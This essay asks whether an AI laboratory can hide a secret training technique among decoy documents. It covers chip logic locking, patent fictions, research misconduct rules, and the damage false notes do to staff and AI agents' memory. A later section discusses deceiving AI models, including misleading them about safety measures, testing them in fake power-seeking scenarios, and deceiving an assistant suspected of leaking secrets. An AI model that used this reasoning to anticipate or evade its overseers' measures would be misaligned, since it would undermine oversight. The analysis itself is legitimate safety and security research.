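When decoys match real documents closely but imperfectly, statisticians can calculate a limit on how well any reader can tell them apart. If a single document is equally likely to be real or a decoy, the best possible reader is right with probability ½ + D/2. Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of documents, between the probability that a real document falls in the set and the probability that a decoy does. If D is 0.1, nobody can be right more than 55% of the time. A reader who has many documents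 and knows they all came from the same source can do better, because small differences add up.

Decoys can be indistinguishable from the real secret when the secret is arbitrary, as with the single bits in Rivest's chaff or a random password hidden among other random passwords. Decoys for the laboratory's settings come fairly close. If a reader can predict from theory only that hard documents should arrive between 55% and 70% of the way through training, he can't tell the true 62% from a false 58% or 67%, provided nothing else on the drive depends on the number.

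A convincing decoy for the main idea of a technique is much harder to make, because it must fit everything else the thief has. The laboratory could remove the recipe from a copy of the drive, ask a strong model to guess it many times from the clues that remain, and use the wrong guesses as decoys. These would fit the clues as far as the model can tell.

Using a model to write the decoys works badly at both extremes. If the model often guesses the true recipe, the clues have already given the secret away, and a thief with the same model will favour that guess whatever else is in the folder. If the model hardly ever guesses it, the true recipe will stand out as the one the model was unlikely to write. Suppose the thief thinks that real research would produce a recipe this unusual one time in 50 and the decoy writer would do so one time in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the two sources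 are equally likely to produce each of the 31 decoys, the true recipe's probability rises from 3% to 39%.

Failed experiments would make better decoys. The laboratory has real notes, written by the same people, on ideas it tried and dropped, with real code and the same kinds of mistakes. It would only have to change the results. A reader would then have to judge whether the idea works. If the thief's model did as well as Opus 5.5 on the competition tasks, and the thief kept only the recipes the model predicted would succeed, the thief would throw out the true one 18% of the time and still have five or six of the 31 decoys left. The altered results would also have to pass the kind of check that Huang and colleagues ran on tables, and the thief would learn a good deal about what the laboratory had tried.

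### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a current model reads decoys for a technique that a laboratory really withholds. The experiments described so far all differ from that test in some way. The research ideas in the prediction studies were not designed to mislead a rival. The invented papers and tables were presented without a drive full of other evidence around them. Students, rather than a model, picked the original from among fake documents, and the programs that tried to clean AURA's stolen database were not general reasoners.

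AI agents have faced deliberate decoys mainly in computer break-ins. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials on a network without decoys. With decoys, it failed in all 30 trials, ten for each of three arrangements, and spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys. This is weak evidence that the decoys prevented theft, because the attacker usually failed without them, but they clearly wasted its effort. The small models that Ghifiardi tested were sometimes fooled and sometimes avoided the trap. Both studies used break-in decoys rather than recipes that an expert would read closely.

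A laboratory could run the missing test itself by taking one of its unpublished techniques, writing decoys for it, and giving the strongest available model a copy of everything a thief might steal. With 31 decoys, guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, and the laboratory could repeat the test with dozens of techniques to see how much better the model does. Outsiders rarely do this because it takes so much work. The 33 comparisons that Wen and colleagues used came from a project in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

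A good result would also go out of date. The laboratory can replace the decoys on its own drive when a better model appears, but it can't change the copies a thief already has, and he can give those to the new model.

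## Telling false from true by experiment

A false recipe can pass every check a reader makes and still fail when someone trains a model with it. The laboratory can imitate the style, figures and coding mistakes of a real experiment, but it can't make the decoy work without giving the thief a second technique.

### Counting the tests

Suppose the thief who copied the true recipe and 31 decoys now has some computers. He trains a small model with each recipe in turn and stops when one reduces the computing needed as claimed. The true recipe is equally likely to come anywhere from first to thirty-second, so he needs (1 + 32) ÷ 2, or 16.5, tests on average. With N decoys, the average is (N + 2)/2.

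Whether that is a lot depends on how much experimenting it took to invent the technique. If the laboratory ran 400 experiments of the same size to find it, most of them on ideas that failed, the thief needs about 4% as many. For stealing the technique to take as many experiments as inventing it, the laboratory would need 798 decoys, none of which the thief could rule out by reading.

The thief can run fewer tests if he has a model read the recipes first and starts with the ones it favours. If the model judges recipes as accurately as Opus 5.5 judged the competition changes, the average falls to about 6.6 tests. If he is in a hurry, he can test all 32 at once, which takes about twice as many tests as trying them one by one in random order but no longer than a single test.

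Smaller savings take more runs to detect. Suppose chance alone shifts the cost of a run by about 5%. A saving of a third is obvious after one run, but to see a saving of 2% clearly, the thief would need about 50 runs with the technique and 50 without.

The formula also assumes that a failed test rules out only one recipe. Suppose the laboratory made its 32 versions by writing five details in two ways each, and each detail affects the bill separately. The thief could find the right form of all five in six runs, by testing one version and then changing one detail at a time. The number of decoys matters much less in that case than how many of them each test rules out. Chip designers have spent more than ten years measuring the difference between the two.

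### Guessing the wiring of a chip

Most companies that design chips pay someone else's factory to make them, and the factory sees the whole design. Split manufacturing divides the design between two factories. An advanced factory that the designer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory with older equipment adds the remaining wiring. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that designers have made working chips this way with a performance loss of about 5%.

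The untrusted factory can try to infer the missing wires from what it has. Design software places connected parts close together to save space and time, so a part's position is a clue to what it connects to. In 2013 researchers used this in a simple attack. For each loose end, they ruled out any partner that would make the circuit feed back into itself, then connected the nearest one left. On test circuits of up to about 3,500 gates (the basic units of logic), they recovered 96% of the hidden connections on average.

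Later attackers used more clues. A gate can drive only a limited load, a loose wire usually points towards its destination, and a connection that would make the chip too slow is probably wrong.

Designers answered by making the clues misleading. The table shows what each method achieved on one small test circuit.

| What the designers did | Connections recovered before | Connections recovered after | Reported cost |
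|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped the positions of some connection points (2013) | 94% | 91% | Not given |
| Rerouted wires and added decoy wire ends (2017) | 92% | 79% | 3% more wire |
| Moved more wires into the hidden layers (2018) | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |
| Laid out a false circuit and corrected it in the hidden layers (2018) | 94% | 0% | Under 10% in power, speed and area |

The false circuit worked better than the swaps because its clues were consistent. The designers scrambled the connections before the software arranged the circuit, so position, wire direction and other clues all pointed to the same wrong answer. Swapping a few points left most of the true clues in place. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) notes that attackers could still recover 87% of connections on average after one early defence.

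Size also protected the chips. On a circuit with 847,000 gates, the best position-based attack recovered only 5.5% of the hidden connections. But one version of that attack narrowed each connection to a neighbourhood that contained the right partner 82% of the time, so it could give a shortlist to someone able to test it.

In 2019 researchers tested a way to work out a chip's missing wiring from the behaviour of a working chip, which they assumed an attacker could buy. They treated the missing wiring as a set of switches that could be in any position, and used the working chip's behaviour to find the positions. In trials on standard test circuits, they recovered a circuit that behaved correctly for every circuit they tried. One had 94,000 gates, and the best guess from its layout had recovered 17% of the connections. The basic version of this attack ignores the layout's clues, so false clues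 should not slow it down. But it needs a working chip, and Perez and Pagliarini point out that chips made for military or space use may never go on sale.

### A lock with millions of wrong keys

The method came from attacks on another defence, logic locking. The designer of a locked chip adds gates and inputs so that the chip works correctly only when the added inputs carry the right key, a string of bits. The factory makes the chips without knowing the key. The designer loads the key into tamper-proof memory on each chip before selling the chips.

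A locked circuit design is an extreme form of chaff. With a 24-bit key, it contains the true circuit and up to 16,777,215 false ones, and only the correct key selects the true one. An attacker trying keys one at a time would need over 8 million attempts on average.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed that he needs far fewer. Their method is called the SAT attack, after a kind of program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker has the locked design and a working chip, and proceeds as follows:

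1. The program finds an input for which at least two of the remaining keys would produce different outputs.
2. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip and records the output.
3. He discards every key that would have produced something else.
4. He repeats this until no input separates the remaining keys, which means that all of them make the chip work.

Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on 441 circuits locked by six published methods and unlocked 418 of them, or 95%, using a small number of inputs. *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, the announcement of the paper, reports that the attack often worked even when the lock added 50% to the chip area.

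Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, tested a small adding circuit with a 24-bit key on random inputs and counted exactly how many keys remained possible after each test.

| Tests so far | Extra gates placed to interfere with each other | Extra gates placed at random | Lock built to resist the SAT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
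| 1 | 131,072 | 98,304 | 16,777,215 |
| 3 | 48 | 49,152 | 16,777,213 |
| 6 | 3 | 8,192 | 16,777,210 |
| 8 | 1 | 8,192 | 16,777,208 |

The interfering gates stopped attackers from working out the key one bit at a time, as intended, but eight random tests still identified the whole key. With randomly placed gates, testing cannot narrow the possible keys below 8,192 because those keys all make the circuit behave identically, so 13 of the 24 bits add no protection.

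All three locks start with the same number of false circuits but withstand very different numbers of tests. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a lock's strength as the number of tests and the time an attack takes, rather than the length of the key. The AI laboratory should likewise judge its decoys by how many tests a thief would need to rule them out, rather than by how many decoys it has written.

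### Locks and attacks since 2015

The lock in the last column belongs to a family that includes SARLock and Anti-SAT. These locks are designed so that a wrong key spoils the output for only one input or very few, so each test rules out about one key. With a long key, the attack would take too long to be practical.

The drawback of locks that resist the SAT attack is that a chip with a wrong key almost always gives the right answer. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) cites theoretical work on this conflict between a lock's error rate and its resistance to the attack. A false circuit that is hard to rule out by testing must behave like the true one in nearly every test, so it would be good enough for many thieves. An attack called AppSAT exploits this by stopping as soon as it has a key that is rarely wrong. *Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) describes another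 attack, which rules out at least two keys per test and defeated locks that designers had strengthened with SARLock.

The same conflict applies to recipes. If a decoy differs from the true recipe in only one setting, and saves 30% instead of 33%, a thief will need many runs to notice, but he will also have most of the saving.

Other attackers studied the lock itself instead of running tests. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) explains that a lock that protects one special input has to store that input somewhere, and that design software leaves traces of it in the gates. Attackers found these traces and read the key from them.

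Designers then built locks from real ciphers, and Aksoy and colleagues defeated one that used the standard cipher AES without breaking AES itself. They looked for the points where signals that depended only on the key met signals from the rest of the circuit. Cutting there removed the whole cipher and left an ordinary lock, which they opened with the SAT attack.

The researchers' replacement combines a smaller cipher with a SARLock-style lock and disguises the connections between them. It withstood the attacks they tried. On one large test circuit, two earlier cipher-based methods produced chips 11.6 and 59.8 times larger than theirs.

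The latest defence, from October 2026, changes the lock on every clock cycle, so an attacker can't simply add up evidence about one fixed circuit. An earlier version scrambled the chip's outputs with a stream of changing bits, but someone with the design could read the signals just before they were scrambled. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) moves the scrambling inside the circuit. In the largest circuit tested, an attacker who doesn't know where the scrambling happens would have to search more than 10^45 combinations of locations.

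Moving it was not enough, because a wide circuit used so many bits of the stream in each cycle that a solver quickly worked out the key. Tambe and colleagues therefore allowed at most seven different bits per cycle, and the solver ran out of time before finding the key. They ran these tests themselves on three small circuits, and a better solver might succeed. The 10^45 figure also shrinks if the attacker can repeat the calculation that chose the places.

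### Trying out a training recipe

A chip designer can sometimes keep attackers from getting a working chip, but an AI laboratory has no equivalent defence, because a thief with a recipe can test on his own computers whether it saves anything. The cost of the test depends mainly on how large a model he has to train before the difference shows.

Suppose a small training run costs $2,000, and a full-sized run costs $50 million and takes three months. If the technique also makes small models cheaper to train, the thief's 16.5 tests cost about $33,000, which a rival laboratory could easily afford. If the saving appears only at full size, the same number of tests costs $825 million. They would also take about four years if the thief's computers can handle only one full-sized run at a time.

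Small tests can also make a method look more effective than it is at full scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a project in which AI agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

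The most expensive decoys for a thief are ideas like this one, which work on small models but poorly on large ones. If 8 of the 31 decoys are of this kind and the true recipe works at both sizes, the thief can test all 32 recipes on small models for $64,000 and narrow them to nine. Finding the true one then takes five full-sized runs on average, or $250 million. A laboratory that trains large models probably already has such ideas in its records. However, the thief would learn something real from each decoy, and might be content with a method that works on small models.

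The laboratory's three-part technique is also hard to work out by experiment because its parts save little separately. A version with one false part fails almost completely, and the thief can't tell which part to change, so each test rules out only about one recipe. But if two true parts together save 2%, he can detect the saving with about a hundred small runs, keep those two parts, and vary only the third.

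### AI agents as testers

To test stolen recipes, a thief used to need computers and also skilled engineers to turn each recipe into working code, so decoys wasted the engineers' time. AI agents now do much of this coding.

Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

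Anthropic also reports that, within fifteen months, models went from reproducing about 20% of published results to nearly all of them when given the original code and data. A thief who had copied a laboratory's code along with its recipes would want a model to do much the same task. The company says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing. The figures for the training task come from the company's own tests of models it sells.

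Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The unpublished papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing for a conference and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

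The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, there were only two, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the way the agents failed matters for decoys. They proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented weak negative results as findings and spent less than half of the money allowed for the model.

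Neither study tested decoys. Checking whether a stolen recipe cuts the computing bill looks more like Anthropic's task than like open-ended research, because the thief knows what counts as success. But an agent that gives up as easily as those in the second study might reject the true recipe. If it does so 30% of the time, then in three thefts out of ten the thief will pay for all 32 tests, find nothing, and might reasonably conclude that every file was a decoy. The laboratory shouldn't rely on such mistakes, since the thief can have the agent repeat the tests with larger models.

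### Slow, costly or visible

Decoys multiply the testing needed to find the real secret. Even a large increase in testing matters little if each test is quick, cheap and private, so decoys protect a secret only to the extent that testing is slow, expensive or visible to the defender.

| Secret hidden among 31 equally plausible decoys | How the thief tests it | What the decoys cost him |
|---|---|---|
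| A training method that works on small models | Small runs on his own computers | About $33,000, or a few days if he tests all 32 at once |
| A training method that works only at full size | Full-sized runs, one at a time | About $825 million and four years |
| A staff password | Logging in to the laboratory's system | A 97% chance that his first attempt raises an alarm |

The password is the easiest of the three to test, but it is also among the best protected because the laboratory sees every attempt, as with Juels and Rivest's false passwords.

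Some of the laboratory's secrets are more like the password. Suppose it keeps secret which patterns in a conversation make its AI service suspend an account for misuse. A thief with 32 descriptions of the rule has to test them on the service itself. There the laboratory can recognise someone working through its decoys and suspend his account before he reaches the true description. He can spread the attempts over many accounts, but each account costs money and gives the laboratory another chance to notice him.

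## What planted falsehoods cost honest research

A thief who steals 32 recipes soon guesses that most are false and tests them before relying on any. The laboratory's own staff trust what their colleagues write down, so they don't test the recipes first.

A key that identifies the falsehoods can spare authorised staff from those meant for an outside thief, but it can't help when the falsehoods are meant to stop uncleared colleagues from piecing together the secret. If the woman on the schedule team had a key that let her discard the false explanations of the grades, she would be left with the true one.

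A false memo stops a researcher from working out the secret only if she believes it, and if she believes it, she will use it in her work. The laboratory can rarely mislead her about the secret without also introducing errors into her work, because the facts that reveal a training technique are mostly facts people need to train models.

### How often a result rests on a falsehood

If 2% of the facts on the shared drive are false, a result that draws on 20 of them has a 33% chance of relying on at least one false fact (1 − 0.98^20).

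| Facts a result draws on | If 0.5% are false | If 2% are false | If 10% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 88% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A project reaches the last row quickly, since a report that combines five results of 20 facts each draws on 100 facts.

Some false inputs do no harm. If 2% of inputs are false and only one in four of those changes the conclusion, then 0.5% of inputs are harmful, and a result that draws on 20 inputs goes wrong about 10% of the time.

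The table is also based on an even spread of falsehoods, whereas the laboratory would place them around its secret. If a fifth of the notes about document order are false, an engineer who relies on 20 of them has a 99% chance of using at least one falsehood. Someone who works on office software may never come across one. The damage would fall mainly on the research that the laboratory values most.

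### One false setting

The true schedule introduces the grade-5 documents after 62% of training. Suppose the laboratory writes 40% in its shared notes to mislead anyone piecing the technique together.

An engineer on the loss team hears that a full-sized run became unstable when the grade-5 documents arrived, and he wants to reproduce the fault in a small model. He isn't cleared to see the run's logs, so he uses the false figure in the notes, which puts their arrival at 40% of the way through training. His small run stays stable because the weight on errors in hard documents rises during training and is still low at 40%. The documents actually arrived at 62%, when the weight was high enough to make the full-sized run unstable.

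The engineer suspects his own code, then the size of the model. After 12 runs at $2,000 each, he concludes that the fault appears only in large models.

The engineer spent $24,000, nearly three-quarters of the $33,000 that a thief would spend on average to find the true recipe among 31 decoys by testing recipes in small runs. Each failed test would rule out a recipe for the thief, but the engineer learned nothing about the timing because he had no reason to vary it in his runs.

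His AI agent then saves a note for later tasks that this fault doesn't show up in small models, so there is no point looking for it there. Months later, an agent that works for the schedule team and knows the true timing prepares a change to the schedule. It reads the note and skips the small test that would have exposed a new instability, which then appears in a full-sized run. If the laboratory has to repeat a week of a three-month run that costs $50 million, it loses nearly $4 million.

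This story is invented, but agents do act on errors in their memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with AgentDriver, an agent that plans a self-driving car's movements by following records of earlier drives. When the researchers added errors to those records, the agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it saved no new records.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent reliably solved without a memory but failed with one. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed an item from its memory, most often a wrong one. The researchers linked each lesson to the run it came from, so the agent could go back and revise it. This cut the loss that memory caused from 6.5% to 4.5%.

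Such links would help less against a decoy. An agent that followed the link from the engineer's lesson would find an accurate record of a real run with 40% in its settings. The agent would need clearance to learn that the 40% was wrong.

### Invented experiments in patents

Patents offer large-scale evidence of what happens when invented results sit among real ones. US rules let an inventor describe an experiment that nobody has run, with predicted results, as long as the description isn't in the past tense. Patent lawyers call these prophetic examples. One patent describes a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. The patient was fictional, and real experiments had found the compound extremely toxic.

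*Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) used the rule about tenses to sort 12.3 million examples from chemistry and biology patents and applications. At least 17% were fictional. In a sample of 1,000 fictional examples, 41% gave detailed results, usually numbers.

Freilich then looked at how scientists used these invented examples. She collected 100 patents that contained no other kind of example and that a scientific publication had cited for a specific point. She went through 912 patents to find them, because scientists never cite most patents. In 99 of the 100 cases, the citation presented the invented work as fact. The one exception was written by a professor with 34 patents and applications of his own.

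The 99% covers only people who cited such a patent, and scientists who recognised an invented example had less reason to do so. Some authors may also have known an example was invented without saying so. Their readers would still have taken a prediction for a finding, and some would have cited the article in turn. Freilich adds that software now collects information from patents automatically. One European institute built a database of 15 million chemical structures this way.

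Most of the differences between decoys and the invented examples in patents make decoys worse. A patent's author is predicting a result, which may prove correct, and the rules forbid deliberate deception, whereas a decoy is false on purpose. Patents also mark invented examples by verb tense, which any reader could learn to recognise. Scientists missed that mark anyway, and a decoy carries none that an uncleared colleague can see.

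Labelling invented examples is the obvious remedy for patents, but it doesn't work for decoys, whose purpose is to confuse people. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, proposed a plain label such as "hypothetical experiment". They interviewed 26 professionals who write patents, and those who used invented examples agreed that labelled ones would give equally strong protection. Patent owners would lose only the benefit of confusing people, such as investors.

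Unlike readers of patents, colleagues can ask the author of a note about it or repeat the run, so they may discover a falsehood inside the laboratory sooner.

### Fabrication and trust

The US health department's rule *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) counts fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as research misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Someone who invents results for a decoy recipe deliberately meets the first part of that definition.

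The rule would not normally apply to an AI company because, according to Mondaq's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, it affects recipients of Public Health Service funding for biomedical or behavioural research. It exempts honest error, so an engineer who reported the 40% in good faith would not have committed misconduct under it. But it covers reckless conduct, which National Law Review's *Research Misconduct ORI Issues Final Rule Modernized and Streamlined Regulations* describes as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A manager who knew about the decoys and let a paper go out unchecked would have trouble showing that they had not been reckless.

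The laboratory could reasonably reply that a false file in a folder no researcher uses isn't a research record, because nobody offers it to science as a finding. That defence is poor when the decoy is a false setting in notes that colleagues use to plan their experiments.

Once staff learned that some entries were false, many would start checking the ones they use. If each check takes 15 minutes, a result that uses 20 inputs takes five hours to check. If 2% of entries are false, finding each falsehood would take an average of 12.5 hours. The quickest check is often to ask someone in another team, which brings together the pieces that the compartments keep apart.

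Staff would also interpret surprising results differently. Suppose 2% of entries are decoys, which disagree with the staff's own measurements 30% of the time, while genuine entries disagree 3% of the time because of honest mistakes. Decoys would then account for about 17% of the disagreements. An engineer who has found something new might assume that he has run into a decoy and drop the finding.

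Decoys also make it awkward to report mistakes. If the engineer tells the owner of the notes that the 40% looks wrong, the owner can correct it, which destroys the decoy, or tell the engineer to leave it alone, which reveals it. Even a vague reply is a clue if the owner normally fixes mistakes quickly.

The laboratory could avoid these effects by keeping the decoys secret from its staff. But if the staff found out, they might doubt its true explanations too, as people did after officials admitted giving a false explanation for the U-2 flights.

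### Taking a falsehood back

If the laboratory decides that the false 40% has done enough damage and deletes it, the engineer's conclusion remains in his report and the lesson remains in the agents' memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects what an agent does from one that the agent writes into a new memory. Deleting the original error doesn't by itself remove the memories based on it, though whoever maintains the memory can look for those too.

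To find them, the laboratory needs a record of which results drew on which files. The log of documents that each assistant session opened would supply part of that record, but it would not include a figure that one engineer mentioned to another over lunch.

An open correction would reach more people, but it would reveal which number was false and that somebody had planted it. Colleagues would infer that the timing is worth lying about. A thief with an old copy of the drive could use the correction to discard that decoy.

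The laboratory could instead include the figure in a routine list of ten genuine corrections. Readers would then have no special reason to recheck their old results, so more of the damage would remain.

### AI agents as colleagues

An AI agent that does research for the loss team is an uncleared colleague too, and it is easier to deceive than a person because the laboratory controls almost everything it reads. Its mistakes can also spread further than those of an engineer, who may spoil one project by believing the 40% figure, because a shared assistant that believes it will give it to every team that asks. Anthropic notes in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have, that an AI's errors can compound or repeat across conversations.

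In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues for a degree of honesty with AI models but accepts some deception. Developers may train models on false information about dangerous subjects, such as how to build weapons of mass destruction, to make the models harder to misuse. They may mislead models about the safety measures around them, so that a hostile model has more trouble getting past them. They may also test models in invented situations, including apparent chances to seize power.

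Finnveden's main argument for honesty concerns bargaining. People may want to offer an AI with harmful goals something in return for revealing them. The AI would have little reason to believe the offer, since developers control its inputs and routinely put it in made-up scenarios. Finnveden proposes that companies never deceive AIs about such deals, that they choose a string of text and always tell the truth when it is present, and that they compensate AIs that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. He also thinks deceiving AIs may be morally wrong if their interests matter in themselves.

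None of these proposals forbids a decoy about document order, because it is not a deal and doesn't carry the string. Finnveden's reasons for accepting deception don't support one either, because they concern preventing catastrophes and the laboratory wants to protect a cheaper way of training. They would apply only if the technique were dangerous in the wrong hands.

He also suggests telling AIs that some of what they have read on a subject is false, without saying which parts. He would not call this deception, and he thinks it would keep most of the benefit. Such a warning is hard to word when it protects a secret technique. Warning the laboratory's agents only about the notes on document order would show them where the secret is, but warning them about the whole drive would make them doubt the notes they need.

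Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, turns the string into a pair of tags around a trusted statement. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and an officer would review every use. The tags would not solve the problem of decoys misleading agents. If the laboratory tagged every true setting, every agent could identify the decoys by their missing tags, including the agents that the decoys were meant to fool. Forethought also wants companies to use the tags rarely, and models not to treat a missing tag as a sign of deception.

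Anthropic's commitment is looser. Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude and will tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. But it weighs honesty against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios, and hopes at least to "help Claude trust us when it counts". A false note about document order is not clearly part of Claude's situation, so the commitment doesn't settle the laboratory's question.

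A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Being honest with AIs* doubted that honesty would earn much trust, arguing that when the stakes are high, good faith is not enough and people need a contract with "real bite". Forethought acknowledges that no law protects AI systems from fraud. If the commenter is right, a company that gives up useful deceptions may get little trust in return.

The best argument for lying to a research agent is that the agent itself may be the threat. A laboratory that suspects its assistant of passing on secrets has the same reason to mislead it as it would have to mislead a disloyal employee, and refusing to answer would show the assistant where to look. But then the laboratory can't rely on the assistant's research either, which may be based on the falsehoods. If the laboratory does rely on an agent, it has reason not to lie to it whether or not AIs have interests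 that matter, because the agent's mistakes harm the laboratory's own work.

### Less costly designs

If the notes had "restricted" in place of the false 40%, the engineer would lose some time asking a cleared person for help, but he would not build on a falsehood. However, a refusal does not remove the clues that people already have. The woman on the schedule team was 80% sure of the secret after three clues, and she would stay at least that sure. The laboratory would have to rely on her discretion or clear her, which would add one more person who knows the secret.

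Decoys do less harm in a folder that no project uses and that the search tool hides from staff and their agents. Some accidents would still happen, as they did to the students who planted decoys on their own computers. But a file that colleagues never read can't change what they infer, so this design works only against intruders. A thief who copies the search tool's list of hidden folders can identify the decoys and discard them, so the laboratory has to keep the list on a separate, well-guarded computer.

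To trace leaks, the laboratory can put its marks in details that nobody relies on, but it can't be sure which details will stay unimportant. If it gives three teams different false durations for the same training run, an agent that later tries to predict how long runs take might collect all three, much as software collects invented results from patents.

A trusted person who knows which facts are false can check the results that draw on them. Physicists have used a version of this safeguard. In September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo observatories, which search for gravitational waves, recorded what looked like the collision of two very dense objects. A few members of the project had secretly added the signal to test the others, who knew that such tests could happen. The researchers spent about six months analysing it and prepared a paper. In March 2011, before publishing, they opened a sealed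 envelope and learned that the signal was false, so nothing false reached the scientific literature.

A checker at the AI laboratory could have stopped the engineer's conclusion before his agent saved it. Her job would be harder than the physicists', because a technique may stay secret for years and she could not open an envelope at the end of each project. She would have to reject the conclusion without saying why, and her objections could still reveal the secret. The engineer could keep submitting the same experiment with different start times until she didn't object. She should therefore limit how many versions of an experiment she will review.

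She would also be a bottleneck. If the laboratory produces 200 results a month and a third of them contain a false input, she would have about 67 to deal with each month, and research agents could produce many more results. A cleared AI agent could check them faster, but it would need the true settings from every compartment and the list of falsehoods, so a thief who got into it would not need to piece anything together.
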